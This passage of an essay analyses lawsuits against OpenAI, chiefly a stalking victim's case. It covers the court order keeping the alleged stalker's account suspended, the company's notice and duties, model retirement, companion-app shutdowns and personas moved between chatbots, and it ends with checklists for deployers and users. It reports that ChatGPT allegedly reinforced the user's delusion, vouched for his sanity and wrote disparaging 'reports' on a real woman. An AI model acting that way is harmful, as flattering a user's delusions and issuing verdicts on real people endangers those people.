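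On the day of the release order, Doe's lawyers asked OpenAI to close the user's account, tell Doe if he tried to get back in, warn any other targets and the police, and hand over his chat logs, according to Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The application says OpenAI agreed the next day only to suspend the account and take some steps against new ones while it reviewed the matter. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the company had suspended the "relevant user accounts", so he may have had more than one.

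On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until a fuller hearing. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the order required OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6 and give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17. OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with Doe's November email, unless the company was referring to the alleged stalker's release from custody.

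OpenAI objected that barring the man from all use of ChatGPT was too broad. It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Volokh notes that OpenAI may choose to cut off a user, but that a court order to do so raises free-speech concerns, especially when the user isn't a party to the case and the judge hasn't heard from him. This objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a three-week suspension after a credible threat.

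The result of the May 6 hearing doesn't appear to be public. Edelson PC's (2026) summary of its cases, dated May 27, lists Doe's suit without an outcome.

### What notice changes

In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. It would struggle to argue that about Doe's former boyfriend after November 13. Doe's negligence claim relies on a California rule that people must not expose others to unreasonable risks from a third person's foreseeable conduct. She also claims negligent entrustment, as someone might against a person who lends a car to a driver he knows is dangerous.

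Neither claim depends on who wrote the persona. A jury could find that most of the fault was the man's, given his thousands of hours of input and his decision to send the reports. But those facts don't explain why OpenAI left his account open after a named victim had asked for help.

Notice has less effect on the rest of the case. By November 13 the harassment had already gone on for seven months, so for that period Doe has to rely on the chatbot's design and the earlier warning signs. The later threats came mostly by voicemail and text message. The complaint clearly connects only one of them, the encoded message, to ChatGPT, and free tools can do the same encoding. OpenAI could argue that a ban in November would have changed little. Doe answers that the persona was still reinforcing the user's belief that she was the source of harm. The logs from November to January are the best evidence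 on this point.

A complaint isn't proof, and a stalker could file one against his victim to get her account closed. So a company that receives a complaint should have to investigate, but not necessarily ban the person. Investigating would have been easy in this case, since OpenAI had already received a link to one of the reports about Doe. But reading chats intrudes on users' privacy. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. Checking one account after a specific complaint is much easier to justify than reading chats routinely.

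Suspending an account is not always enough either. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting allege that OpenAI's safety team judged the future shooter a credible threat in June 2025 and urged the company's leaders to tell the police. The leaders allegedly closed her account without telling the police, and she kept using the service through a second account. In February 2026 she killed eight people. Edelson PC, which represents the families in seven of the suits, notes that OpenAI has acknowledged not alerting the police and that Sam Altman has apologized.

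OpenAI says it has banned the North Carolina woman whose husband accuses ChatGPT of helping her plan to kill him, and that it is cooperating with the police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill*. Warnings can also come from the person in danger. Tech Observer reports that Paul Hebert, who sued OpenAI in May 2026 over psychological harm, alleges that the company didn't respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025.

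### Retiring GPT-4o and closing ByteDance's companions

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to Doe's complaint. If her former boyfriend had returned to ChatGPT in April, he would have used a different model, though it might still have read his old instructions, memories and chats. When Moore and colleagues replayed harmful conversations, GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviors far less often than GPT-4o did. Retiring a model can therefore protect people whose personas nobody has reported.

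Retiring a model also takes it away from people whose personas did no harm. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT once, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. Users could move their instructions and memories to the new model, but its manner was different. Replika's users had a similar experience in 2023. Retirement also makes replay tests harder for outsiders, so a company that faces lawsuits over a model should keep a working copy for the courts.

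ByteDance closed its companion service in the summer of 2026, as new Chinese rules took effect. This was a blunter remedy because it removed the companions themselves. Li Linlin, who lost her AI boyfriend, told Fu that she cried for days and that the replacement app ByteDance suggested wasn't the same. Some people uninstalled the apps in protest or urged others to phone the authorities. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer who was less attached to AI services, said one had supported her when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and had no friends her own age there.

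Li's grief could also be evidence of the dependence that worried regulators. But nothing in Fu's report suggests that her companion had harmed her before it disappeared. When the danger isn't urgent, a company can give users advance notice, a copy of their chats and time to say goodbye. It shouldn't give the same notice to a stalker, who could use the time to produce more material or delete evidence.

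### Personas that move between companies

Some of the Chinese users tried to rebuild their companions by uploading old chats to other apps. A persona moved this way combines text from one company's product with another company's model.

Suppose Doe's former boyfriend had copied his reports into a second company's chatbot when OpenAI closed his account in August. The new model's input would have included what looked like a professional assessment scoring Doe 26% for integrity. If the model then wrote a crueler report, the second company should answer for it, because it chose the model and its safeguards. The company would have even less excuse if it had invited people to import their companions, because it could have tested how its model handled imported chats.

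OpenAI would still be responsible for the original reports, and for some of the later harm if the second model merely repeated them. But it couldn't correct the copy or stop the new persona. The man would be more to blame than before, because he would have moved the persona to get around a ban. That added blame wouldn't apply to someone like Li, who only wants her companion back.

When a user moves a persona to another company's chatbot, the new company doesn't receive the warnings the first one got. Doe emailed OpenAI about the danger, but to warn another company, she would have had to find out which other chatbot he was using and report him again. Companies could share warnings about banned users. However, OpenAI told this man that it had deactivated his account by mistake, and if companies shared a list, a mistake like that could get someone banned from every chatbot. It would be safer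 to share a warning only after a person has reviewed a specific threat.

### Checklists

For a deployer that learns of a harmful persona:

- Save the chats, instructions, memory, system prompt and model version before changing anything. Doe needed a court order to get the logs.
- Read each new report alongside earlier flags and emails about the same account. OpenAI had received a link to a report about Doe more than two months before she wrote.
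- Look for harms other than the one that set off the flag. An account can be a false alarm for weapons and still contain evidence of stalking.
- Write down the reason for reversing a suspension. Doe's suit asks the court to require this.
- When suspending an account, check for new ones and decide separately whether to call the police. The Tumbler Ridge suits allege that OpenAI failed to do either.
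- Give users notice and a copy of their chats before retiring a harmless companion. Li never got to say goodbye.

For a user:

- Ask another person whether the persona has gone wrong. Doe's former boyfriend asked ChatGPT, which allegedly vouched for his sanity.
- Save a copy before deleting anything, including screenshots. One that Doe hadn't thought important became part of her case.
- Remove the instruction or memory behind the problem, then start a new chat. The old replies can keep the persona going.
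- Don't send anyone a persona's verdict on a real person. The reports about Doe relied on one man's side of the story.
- Report serious harm in writing and keep the reply. Doe's emails are her best proof of what OpenAI knew.
- Leave the harmful passages behind when moving a persona to another app. The new model will read them too.
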